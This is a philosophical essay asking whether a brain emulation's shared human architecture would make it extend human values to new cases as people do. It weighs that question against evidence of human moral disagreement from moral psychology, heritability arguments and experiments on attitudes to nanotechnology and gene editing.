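# Human moral disagreement and whether a shared brain architecture fixes how values generalize

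## Brain emulation and the extension of values to new cases

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has yet made one of a human being. Some people expect an emulated human to be safer than a powerful artificial mind designed from scratch, because an emulation would have our kind of brain and so would apply human values to new situations roughly as we would. That expectation depends largely on how far having the same kind of brain makes two minds extend their values in the same way. Humans already share the same kind of brain, so most of the evidence comes from moral psychology, behaviour genetics and philosophy.

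### How an emulation differs from an imitation

The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes scanning a particular brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on suitable hardware, with a simulated or robotic body attached. Researchers would need an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they would not need to understand how a brain produces thought. The behaviour of the whole should follow from the parts and their rules.

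Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, and in a footnote they put the difference in symbols. Write x(t) for the state of the brain at time t, I for what comes in through the senses, and O for what comes out as behaviour. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries one state to the next and g is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A model simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs, by whatever means. It emulates the brain only if its own internal rule is also f, give or take a relabelling of the states. Real brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no model would track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore settle for something softer: an emulation may drift away from the original, provided it stays within the range of what the original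 might have done under the same noise.

The distinction between emulating a brain and imitating its output matters most in new cases. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a hypothetical language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but it will probably go wrong on matters the diary never touched, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. Asked about a childhood memory the writer never recorded, the model would most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This difference explains why anyone would copy a brain when copying its output is much easier.

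Researchers are a long way from copying a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Complete wiring diagrams, down to individual synapses, exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size and has roughly 16,000 identified cells, but only 104 of its neurons have been fully proofread. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, names a worm model as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. The model can move like a worm, but it cannot learn because its connection strengths never change,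 and it does not copy any individual worm. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* treats human emulation as inevitable and puts it a few decades away.

### Who expects an emulation to be safe

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list research, economics, personal survival and philosophy as reasons for pursuing emulation, but not safety. The workshop behind the document deliberately left ethics aside. Three years later, Sandberg (2011) made the safety argument explicitly in *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a post to a futurist mailing list. Sandberg wrote that human motivation is "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor", and that software based on brain emulation would have human-like motivations by default.

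Sandberg's reasoning starts from the difficulty of designing a mind from scratch. The designer has an incomplete list of acceptable behaviours and must find a motivation that produces all of them without misbehaving in situations the list omits. Sandberg called this the "inverse ethics problem" and doubted that it was any easier than ordinary ethics. An emulation seems to avoid this problem, since nobody has to write the motivation down. Richard Loosemore, on the same mailing list, had come to the opposite conclusion. He held that engineers could control the motivation of a designed mind but not that of an unmodified upload (an emulated human). Sandberg described his post as a loose summary of two or three years of discussion among colleagues, so it is fair to read it as more than one person's hunch but less than a worked-out argument.

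Bostrom (2012) makes the point more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will*, which lists "predictability through inheritance" as one way to foresee what a superintelligent mind would want. A mind created directly from a human template might inherit the template's motivations, and might keep some of them even after its makers enhance its abilities. But Bostrom warns that uploading the mind, or later running and enhancing it, could easily corrupt those goals. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary for an online reading group of a chapter from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists the inheritance of human values as one of three supposed advantages of emulation and gives two reasons Bostrom doubts it. Copying someone's values may take a more faithful emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so a commercially useful emulation could have damaged values. Humans are also often not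 very nice, which makes human nature a questionable template. In *Whole brain emulation*, a careers-advice profile that adapts Bostrom's chapter, 80,000 Hours adds that human motives might not survive in an environment as alien as a computer.

Neither of them rested the whole case on values. Sandberg also expected emulations to improve slowly and to exist in large numbers, so that the usual ways of keeping unreliable people in check, such as policing and markets, would still work. That part of the case doesn't depend on the claim about values.

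More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues report, in a single sentence on why people pursue emulation, that some anticipate AI systems "whose native architecture mirrors our own", which might make it easier to align machine behaviour with human values. This reason relies on the design of the brain, whereas Bostrom's relied on descent from a particular person. The two are easy to confuse. A perfect copy of a person would have that person's values almost by definition. It is a further claim that a mind with the human design would, because of that design, extend human values to new situations as humans do. That claim depends on what the design determines, and it could be false even if every emulation were perfect. Human disagreement gives reason to doubt it. The 2026 memo touches on this difficulty briefly, noting that if human values vary so much that one emulation does not represent the rest,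 anyone who wanted a sample of human values would have to scan proportionally more people, and the scan destroys the brain.

### Extending a value beyond the cases that formed it

Suppose a woman values honesty. Her father has died, and her brother proposes using a program trained on years of their father's messages to write to their mother in the father's voice. Would that be honest?

Her honesty developed in situations where someone could end up with a false belief, such as when she had to decide whether to admit breaking something, pad an expenses claim or tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Here the mother knows that her husband is dead and that a program is writing. The program is acceptable if the woman has cared about not planting false beliefs, but not if she has cared about not attributing to people words they never said, even though the mother knows. Until now both principles have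 required the same conduct, so her past conduct does not settle which of them she holds. Quite possibly there was no fact about which she held until her brother made his proposal.

Value extrapolation means extending existing values to a case unlike those in which they formed, as she now has to do. It differs from applying a value to a familiar kind of case with some facts missing. If she were unsure whether her mother understood that the messages came from a program, she could find out and then apply her existing rule. But she can know everything about the program and still have to decide what honesty means in this case. Sandberg's designer faces the same problem from the outside, because any number of motivations fit a finite list of approved behaviours.

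### What lies behind a verdict

Suppose she says no and her brother says yes. Four things could have determined each answer, and the safety claim concerns only the first, architecture. Architecture, which she and her brother share, is the species-typical design of the brain: its regions, cell types, main connections and learning rules.

Their learned states differ. A learned state consists of the connection strengths and memories that one person's life has left in their brain, and hers might include the memory of an adult who once lied to her about something serious. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar distinction in their scale of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and capacity to learn, while an "individual" emulation must also retain most of the memories and skills of one particular brain, so a model could meet the generic standard without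 having anyone's memories. The two kinds of emulation also call for different levels of detail. The roadmap treats the connections between whole brain regions as universal to the species, but John Fiala, a workshop participant, thought that capturing what is specific to one brain would require modelling at least individual spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses. Others thought it would also require the electrical properties of the cell membrane. The memo likewise estimates that most of the differences between individuals are in the wiring and few are in the rules by which neurons update.

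The two of them may also be responding to different situations, even when they use the same words. She may be picturing a program that runs for years and charges a subscription, while he pictures a single letter on an anniversary. An emulation would face some situations that no human ever has, such as learning that somebody has made a thousand copies of it.

The way a person reflects is harder to separate from the other factors, since habits of thought are partly learned and partly set by how much a human brain can hold in mind at once. It should still be considered separately because it can change the answer. The same woman, with the same values and the same facts, might say no after a minute and yes after a month. Her answer might also depend on whether she first compares the program to a forged letter or to an actor playing a historical figure, whom she talks to, and what she accepts as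 settling the matter.

In the roadmap's notation, architecture belongs mostly to the rule f, learned state to x, and the situation to the input I. Reflection is the series of steps between question and answer, along with any new inputs the person seeks out on the way. The fit is rough, because the brain's main connections are as much a part of its state as of its rule. Two brains with the same f and different x can respond differently to the same input, but they won't necessarily. Marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl finish at the bottom, while marbles dropped on a corrugated roof finish in the nearest groove. If human values behave like marbles in the bowl, a shared architecture would, given time, bring people with very different lives to the same verdict, which would support the safety claim. If they behave like marbles on the roof, the architecture would allow several verdicts, and the one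 a person reached would depend on the life they had lived. The equation allows either, so the answer depends on what people actually do.

### How identical "identical" is

The idea that all humans share one brain architecture is an idealization. There are evolutionary reasons to expect a common design, but individual brains differ measurably in their details. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill and calls their brains "nearly identical" in neural architecture. Someone looking at both brains might not be able to tell whose was whose, and they would seem even more alike under a microscope, with the same cortical layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. The comparison shows how small a region human minds occupy among all possible minds. Yet people would not have treated Arendt's and Hill's moral advice as equivalent, and Bostrom adds in a footnote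 that differences that look small can be functionally profound.

Small departures from the brain's design may matter a good deal. The 2026 memo notes that common antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) impair memory formation, and sleep loss disrupts memory consolidation, although none of these changes the brain's overall plan. The memo's inference is that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably still be coherent, but would drift from the original as a person might under long-term medication, remaining recognizably similar but differing in learning, emotional regulation and personality.

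Treating all human architectures as the same therefore helps the safety claim by assuming a fidelity that a real emulation might lack. But it also rules out a reply that a defender of the claim might want to make, that people disagree because their brains differ slightly. A defender could drop the idealization and make that reply, but if differences as slight as those between two healthy human brains are enough to make values generalize differently, then slight errors in an emulation could do the same.

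## The argument from human disagreement, premise by premise

If two people have the same kind of brain, face the same new case and keep disagreeing about it, then having that kind of brain did not settle the answer. In steps, the argument is:

1. Humans share an architecture.
2. They extend their values to new cases in incompatible ways, and they persist in doing so.
3. If architecture fixed how values extend to new cases, minds with the same architecture would extend their values alike.
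4. Therefore architecture does not fix how values extend to new cases.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The case for the first premise comes from evolutionary biology. The second is harder to establish than it looks, because people often disagree about moral questions for reasons unrelated to their values. The third is close to a truism only if "fixed" is meant in a strong sense, and a defender of the safety claim may not have meant it that way.

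### Why complex brain machinery is nearly universal

Humans share a brain architecture by definition, since architecture means the species-typical design. The claim that this shared design covers much of the mind needs an argument. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that it covers nearly everything complicated. They were trying to reconcile a universal human nature with geneticists' finding that every person carries a unique combination of genes and differs from other people in tens of thousands of ways, which seems to leave little room for one.

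Their solution starts from the fact that a complex organ system depends on hundreds or thousands of genes whose products have to fit together. Sexual reproduction takes a random half of each parent's genes and combines the halves. Suppose that only women carried the genes for a womb, milk glands and the hormone receptors that go with them, and only men carried the genes for male organs. Their children would inherit only part of each set and could not reproduce as either sex. Such genes can work together reliably only if everyone carries all of them. Men carry the genes for female organs, and a genetic switch on the Y chromosome determines which set the body uses.

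The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the argument with arithmetic in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose a mechanism needs six genes, each carried independently by one person in ten. The chance of carrying all six is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million, so the genes bring almost no advantage and natural selection does not spread them. A complex mechanism therefore has to build up gene by gene, with each new gene spreading once the genes it depends on are nearly universal. One reader objected in the comments that "nearly universal" is too strong. If a fifth of the population carries gene A, then gene B, which needs A, still gets a fifth of its full advantage and may spread, provided it does no harm on its own. That seems right for two genes, but the objection weakens as the number of genes rises. With a hundred genes, even if nine people in ten carried each one, only about one person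 in 38,000 would have the full set. Yudkowsky concludes, as he had earlier (Yudkowsky 2006), that any complex machinery in the human mind has to be a human universal, a rule evolutionary psychologists call the psychological unity of humankind.

The rule allows differences of degree. A gene that makes one part slightly larger, faster or more sensitive doesn't depend on a hundred other genes, so it can vary from person to person without breaking anything. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that everyone likewise has a mechanism governing aggression, with a threshold that varies, so some people are more easily provoked than others. They compare the overall effect of genetic variation to starting with identical brains and placing 10,000 microscopic lesions at random in each. They also allow for some differences in kind, where a single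 gene acts as a switch (as it does for sex) or where a simple trait is most advantageous when it is rare.

People may disagree morally even if they differ only in how strongly they feel the same things. The woman and her brother, who disagree about letters in their dead father's voice, may both dislike putting words in his mouth and both want to comfort their mother. If those two feelings are about equally strong, a slight difference in either one is enough for one sibling to say yes and the other no. Genes are less likely to explain disagreement between whole societies. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, with 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same race and 7 per cent between races.

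Their case is strongest for anatomy. They extend it to the mind because they see no reason why evolution should have worked differently there. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much of morality the argument covers. Humans may have evolved machinery specifically for moral judgment, in which case everyone has it. But if people learn their moral views from others, then everyone has the machinery for that learning, and the views themselves could vary as much as languages do.

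### When a disagreement is fundamental

Brandt (1967), in *Ethical Relativism*, calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist even if both sides agreed completely about the properties of the thing in question. He imagines a society whose members think it right for children to kill their parents at a certain age or stage of feebleness, a practice outsiders strongly disapprove of. If the members believe that a parent who dies at that point will fare better in the afterlife, both sides may agree that a child should do whatever the parent's long-run welfare requires, and disagree only about the afterlife. In the full sense of the term, a fundamental disagreement would also persist after every error of reasoning had been corrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls such disagreement "radical", meaning that it would persist in the most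 favourable circumstances human inquirers could hope for.

Moral realists, who think moral questions have objectively correct answers, often try to show that actual disagreements are not of this sort. The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias call these attempts "defusing explanations", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry also uses. A defender of the safety claim can use them too. Perhaps the brother thinks their mother will always remember that a program is writing, while the woman expects their mother to gradually forget. That disagreement is about facts, and a few months of letters might settle it. Or perhaps he hopes the letters will spare him some visits, and self-interest is biasing his judgment.

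One party to a moral disagreement may also be confused about what their own values imply. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a man called Bob who grew up as a Christian and now regards that influence on his morals as illegitimate. Without his noticing, it still determines his view of abortion, so he wrongly believes that his condemnation of it follows from the values he now accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement gives prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection as other possible causes. It also notes that some disagreements are only apparent. If people in one society accept polygamy and people in another reject it, each group may be judging it only for conditions like its own.

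Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that differing beliefs could not explain, and thought he had found one between the Hopi of the American Southwest and white Americans. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. An informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt tried to find out whether the Hopi believed that animals felt no pain or were rewarded after death, and found neither belief. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude.

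Doris and his co-authors prefer an example from the United States, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral psychology describes. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white southerners still have a "culture of honor", in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary. They sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictitious job applicant with one criminal conviction. In one version, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the other, he had killed a man in a fight after the man told people in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and invited the applicant outside. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were. The regions did not differ over the car thief, so southerners were not simply more sympathetic to anyone with a criminal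 record.

In a laboratory study, a stranger bumped into some male students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 per cent in the insulted southerners and about 35 per cent in the insulted northerners. It rose by about 40 per cent in both southerners and northerners who were not insulted.

The usual defusing explanations don't fit the letters well. Employers in both regions read the same account of the fight, so they had the same facts about it. None of them stood to gain from excusing the killing, and a southerner could consistently extend the same allowance to any man in the applicant's position. Doris and his co-authors also know of no independent evidence that southerners reason worse. A defender of convergence could still say that southerners would change their minds if they vividly grasped how much violence their code causes. Doris and his co-authors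 answer that southerners might accept the violence to uphold their honour, and that anyone who predicts a change of mind has to say why they expect it.

Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser object that the data show a difference in how strongly people disapprove of violence, not a real moral disagreement. They think a study of Mayan communities in Chiapas, Mexico, is better evidence. City-dwelling Maya and Western internet users judged it worse to cause a harm by acting than by failing to act, while rural Maya saw no difference. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts the whole method, because an act takes its meaning from its culture and an observer can't be sure that two peoples are judging the same thing. Brandt had raised this difficulty himself, asking whether theft is the same act in societies with different systems of property. Doris and his co-authors reply that if the difficulty were insurmountable,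 nobody could use such evidence to argue for moral agreement either.

A more troublesome objection is that people may not have reflected on the norms they disagree about. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, replies to Doris and his colleagues by drawing on hypotheses about how people acquire moral norms and make everyday judgments. If people mostly absorb norms from those around them and seldom examine them, their disagreements reveal little about what would survive careful thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on disagreement, it is premature to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers disagree about whether some influences, such as emotion, count as distortions. That caution seems right. The honour studies make fundamental disagreement likely but don't establish it.

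### How much disagreement the argument needs

Whether premise 2 requires fundamental disagreement depends on the safety claim it is used against. Disagreements that come only from different factual beliefs do not support the premise, because the two people may be extending the same value in the same way. Disagreements that come from self-interest or confusion can support it, since an emulated person would have both. If the safety claim is that an emulation will in practice extend values as other people do, then ordinary, persistent disagreement counts against the claim, even when bias or confusion causes the disagreement. Only someone who claims that humans would agree after ideal reflection can exclude such cases, and they have to show that the reflection would happen and would work.

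The honour studies fall short of supporting premise 2 in another way. An insult in a bar is an old kind of case, and northerners and southerners probably valued honour differently long before they read the letter. They might extend their different values by the same method. Clear evidence that people extend values differently would come from people who agree about the old cases but disagree about a new one. The woman and her brother are an example if they have always agreed about lies, expenses claims and unwelcome truths.

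Brandt gives a reason to expect this pattern. By the 1960s social scientists had largely abandoned the idea that moral codes vary almost without limit, and recognized some universals, such as disapproval of homicide and cruelty. One explanation is that a society can hardly survive without rules about child-rearing, personal safety and the division of labour. Brandt therefore expected agreement on matters that affect survival or tolerable social relations, and fundamental differences elsewhere. If he is right, some of the agreement that seems to come from a shared brain architecture may have come from the demands of living together. Those demands have had no time to shape rules about anything new, such as letters from a dead man.

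### What it would mean for architecture to fix a verdict

The third premise depends on the meaning of "fixed". Write V(a, e) for the verdict that a mind with architecture a and life experience e reaches on some new case. The strongest claim is that architecture alone suffices, so that

V(a, e) = V(a, e′) for any two lives e and e′.

Two people with the same brain architecture are enough to refute this claim if they judge the same case with the same facts and reach opposite verdicts. On this reading, premise 3 is true and the argument succeeds.

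A more cautious defender could claim only that two minds with the human architecture and the same life experience would reach the same verdict, apart from some noise. Human disagreement cannot refute this claim, because no two people have lived the same life. Even identical twins who grow up in one house have different friends, illnesses and accidents. The claim is quite likely true, but it is less reassuring than it seems. It implies that anyone who wants a mind to extend values as a particular person does must give it that person's experience, or the traces it left in their brain, as well as a human architecture.

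The human brain architecture might also be necessary for extending values as humans do. Disagreement among humans doesn't refute this claim either, since everyone involved has that architecture. Refuting it would require finding a mind with a different architecture that extended human values to new cases the way people do. The claim could be true even if human verdicts varied enormously, because an architecture can be necessary without determining which verdicts people reach.

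Perhaps nobody believes that architecture alone suffices, and Tooby and Cosmides certainly don't. They distinguish a person's innate psychology, which they think is universal, from the psychology the person displays, which depends on the environment the innate machinery has been exposed to. They even expect evolution to have favoured machinery that responds differently in different places, making people aggressive where others prey on passive people, and peaceful where aggression is punished. Nisbett and Cohen's history of honour in the American South fits that expectation. They trace southern honour to settlers from the herding regions of Britain, where thieves could drive off a man's livestock, the law offered little protection, and a reputation for retaliation was useful. On this account, southerners and northerners disagree because the same machinery developed under different conditions.

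Sandberg expected emulations to have human-like motivations, but he did not say that they would all agree, and the motivations of the southern and the northern employer are equally human. The argument from disagreement blocks the further inference that an emulation will extend our values as we would because it has a human brain. That inference requires either that architecture alone be enough or some further premise about experience. The argument leaves open that a human brain may keep a mind's verdicts within some range, and that the verdicts of minds with other designs may fall far outside it.

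### Why a shared factor explains no differences

A shared architecture can have a large influence on people's moral verdicts even though it explains none of the differences between those verdicts. In *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (1996), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the causes of a trait from the causes of differences in it. Genes cause people to have five fingers on each hand. Yet the heritability of finger number, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences, is almost certainly very low. The genes for five fingers are nearly the same in everyone, so they can't explain why one person has four. Most people with fewer than five fingers lost them in an accident or had a problem in fetal development, as happened when pregnant women took the drug thalidomide.

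A trait can also be highly heritable even though genes don't build it the way they build fingers. When only women wore earrings, the heritability of wearing them was high because the difference between wearers and non-wearers correlated with a chromosomal difference.

The same reasoning applies to architecture. Suppose a score measures each mind's verdict on some question, and the score is the sum of a design term D, which depends only on architecture, and a personal term P, which depends on everything particular to the individual. Let P have variance 1, and let it be unrelated to D. The share of the variation in verdicts that comes from design is then

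Var(D) / (Var(D) + Var(P)).

Among humans, D is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero and the design share is 0 / (0 + 1) = 0. If we add an equal number of minds with a different architecture, whose D is 10 higher and whose personal terms vary just as much, each mind's D lies 5 away from the combined average. The variance of D is then 5², or 25, and the design share rises to 25 / (25 + 1), about 96 per cent. The share rises even though no human's verdict has changed and architecture contributes as much to each one as it did before.

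The 96 per cent figure depends as much on who is in the population as on how minds work. With only one mind of the new design for every 99 humans, it falls to about 50 per cent. It also depends on the gap between the two groups' design terms. If the groups are equally large and the gap is g standard deviations of the personal term, design accounts for g²/(g² + 4) of the variation, which is half when g is 2 and a fifth when g is 1. The gap of 10 is illustrative, and nobody has measured a real one.

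Block describes a population in which the genetic share is zero for the same reason. If somebody raised a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich in very different surroundings, their IQs would vary, but the heritability of IQ among them would be zero because they would have no genetic differences. Humans resemble the clones in that they all share a brain architecture. Twin studies divide the differences between people into genetic and environmental parts, so they cannot measure the influence of a design that all the twins share.

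Adding D and P is a simplification, because architecture includes the rules by which a brain learns and so partly determines how any experience affects a person. Tooby and Cosmides make this point about genes and environment, which they think interact so thoroughly that nobody can divide the result into a share due to each. If design and experience interact the same way, the design share may have no single correct value, even in a fixed population. Architecture would still explain none of the differences among minds that shared it.

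### Human differences beside those between possible minds

A defender of emulation can accept that humans disagree but reply that their disagreements are small compared with the differences between possible minds. In the example, the human spread is 1 and the gap to other designs may be 10 or 1,000. Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind. He infers from the psychological unity of humankind that people must all be "very nearly clones". In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* he suggests that two people who argue about abortion should presume that they share a moral frame of reference and that at least one of them is mistaken about what it implies. He contrasts them with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that values only the number of paperclips. This machine has no dispute with a pencil maximizer, because neither is mistaken and they just do different things. Yudkowsky thinks it would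 be extreme to say the same of two humans.

One of his readers asked what data showed that most moral disputes come from missing information, poor reasoning or defects, when humans plainly differ in what they want. Another, who did not eat steak, asked someone who did whether any facts about the brains of cattle could bring them to agree. The steak-eater said no. He accepted the facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. This is only one person's report about himself, but it has the form of a fundamental disagreement.

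The evidence Yudkowsky does offer concerns shared psychological traits more than shared moral judgments. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and feeling sexual jealousy. An anthropologist can assume that a newly contacted tribe tells stories, but has to find out which ones. Similarly, all peoples might make promises and still disagree about whether a promise binds a copy of the person who made it.

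Whether human differences count as small also depends on what they are compared with. A reader of that essay pointed out that humans may be almost identical compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously from a human point of view. The possibility of larger differences doesn't make the existing ones easier to live with. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the related point that nobody has yet shown that shared genes and cognitive architecture make humans similar enough.

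The most direct evidence would come from minds of other designs. Researchers could teach them familiar moral cases until they agreed with people about those, then compare their judgments with people's on new cases. If their judgments fell within the human range, the reply would fail, and human architecture would not be necessary either. The reply would be much stronger if their judgments fell far outside that range. With humans alone, researchers could give pairs of people who disagree about a new case the same facts, point out any inconsistencies, and see how much disagreement remains. A large amount would count against Yudkowsky's view that the parties mostly share a frame of reference and misread it.

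The moral disagreement observed among humans comes from lives that people have actually led, all of them in human bodies and nearly all among other people. Researchers could also check whether disagreement over new cases keeps growing as they compare people whose lives are less and less alike. If it levels off, architecture probably does hold human verdicts within limits. If it keeps growing, a mind with a human brain and an unprecedented life could reach verdicts well outside the range humans have reached so far.

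## Disagreement over new technologies and human enhancement

By the time pollsters ask about a new technology, most people have picked up a view of it from friends, newspapers or politicians. In December 2006, the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan and four colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. More than 80 per cent of the participants had heard little or nothing about it, so the experiment comes close to observing value extrapolation as it happens.

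### Forming a view of nanotechnology

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, divided about 1,850 people into two groups. About 1,500 read only a definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so read the definition and two more paragraphs. One listed possible benefits, such as food containers that kill bacteria, cheaper energy and new treatments for disease. The other listed possible dangers, including particles that might harm anyone who breathed them in and invisible monitoring devices that might threaten privacy. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and whether slightly or greatly so. Their answers were scored on a 4-point scale, with higher scores for a more favourable view.

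They also measured each person's outlook on society with 30 questionnaire items. Hierarchical individualists favour clear lines of authority and want markets and individuals left alone. Egalitarian communitarians favour equality and collective responsibility. The two types already differ about older dangers such as nuclear power and air pollution, which hierarchical individualists tend to take less seriously. The average scores were:

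| Outlook | Definition only | Definition, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |

Among people who had only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were, if anything, slightly keener on nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists. Among people who read the same two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were keener by 0.24. The overall average was almost the same for readers and non-readers of the paragraphs (2.66 and 2.65), so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the information had no effect.

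The experiment is also evidence against the hopeful idea that people disagree only because they need to learn more. Of those who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81 per cent thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But those who knew about it also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. People who are relaxed about risk in general are probably also more likely to read about new technologies.

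The effects were small. A shift of 0.16 is about a twentieth of the distance between the most hostile and most favourable answers. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only movement in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. If the four types were equally common, fewer than 90 people of each type read the extra paragraphs. Kahan's later chapter, *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, shows much larger differences, but its percentages were simulated from a statistical model rather than counted from people's answers. With only the definition, 61 per cent of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians saw more benefit than risk. With the extra information, 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists and 23 per cent of egalitarian communitarians did.

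The participants also judged risk rather than right and wrong. Kahan describes the resulting conflict as "not over values, but over facts". That seems mostly right, although whether the risks outweigh the benefits depends partly on how bad someone thinks it is to lose privacy. And the two types started with different values, so the experiment doesn't show people extending the same values in different directions.

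### Whose arguments people trust

Kahan's group ran a second experiment in the summer of 2007, which Kahan and Rejeski (2009) describe in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. About 400 people read only a short description of nanotechnology. Another 400 read the description and two arguments, one for suspending development until scientists knew more about the dangers and one for continuing in the meantime. Individualists who read the arguments were again less worried than those who had not, and communitarians were more worried. Hierarchs and egalitarians did not diverge by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment only partly replicated the first result.

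The researchers then showed another 800 people the same arguments, attributed to invented university experts. They gave each expert a photograph and books with titles such as *Why Big Government Doesn't Work* and *People Before Profit!*, and had other volunteers judge beforehand which outlook each expert seemed to hold. When an egalitarian expert called for suspension and a hierarchical one opposed it, readers divided more sharply. When the experts swapped arguments, egalitarian readers became keener on nanotechnology than hierarchical ones. When experts of both outlooks were equally likely to appear on either side, the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians nearly vanished, although people still disagreed with one another.

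If changing the speaker can reverse a disagreement, it is probably not fundamental, meaning that it would not survive full agreement on the facts and sound reasoning. This supports the hope that human values converge. It is less reassuring for anyone who plans to rely on an emulation, because people with the same outlook who were given the same arguments took different sides depending on which professor was speaking. An emulation of one of them would presumably be just as easy to sway.

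The choice of example also mattered. In a third experiment, with 1,600 people, individualists saw more benefit in nanotechnology when the researchers emphasized its use in consumer goods, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. Emphasizing its use in monitoring pollution had the opposite effect. The researchers then tried to appeal to everyone by describing firms that would profit from cleaning up the environment, but this failed. Telling people that nanotechnology could protect them from something alarming, such as arsenic in groundwater, made them more worried about nanotechnology.

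Kahan attributes these results to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about a danger that suit the values of one's group. Other researchers have found less of this tendency than he did. *Truth over identity?* (2022) tested the theory on beliefs about climate change, using data from 44,378 people in 23 countries, and found only weak support. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* reports surprisingly little disagreement between American partisans on a wide range of contentious scientific issues. It also found that people who were better at reasoning generally accepted the science, whereas Kahan's theory predicts that they would defend their own side more skilfully. Neither paper retested views on nanotechnology.

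The philosopher Alex Davies offers a more charitable explanation in *Science Communication, Cultural Cognition and the Pull of Epistemic Paternalism*. People with different politics may have different background beliefs, which make different conclusions reasonable. Someone who has worked for careful manufacturers and someone whose town had a chemical spill could both read Kahan's two paragraphs without bias and still reach different conclusions. If so, the disagreement is factual, but two more paragraphs won't resolve it, because each reader's background beliefs come from a lifetime of experience.

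### Editing genes and choosing embryos

Renner, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 2,517 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (2026). About 48 per cent agreed at least somewhat that humanity should not have the power to edit the germline, the genes that people pass on to their descendants. About 60 per cent thought gene editing would cross boundaries that nobody should cross, and about 20 per cent disagreed.

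About 64 per cent of Republicans put the risk to society in the top two categories of a five-point scale, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats. Yet in Kahan's first experiment, conservatives who read about nanotechnology were slightly more favourable to it than liberals who did. Neither side is simply for or against new technology, so whatever people extend from older cases must be more specific than a general attitude to technology.

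Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about what public debate over gene editing should focus on. Among Democrats, 63 per cent wanted it to focus on the science and 14 per cent on the public's values, compared with 38 and 36 per cent of Republicans. More debate may not bring people closer together when they disagree about what it should cover.

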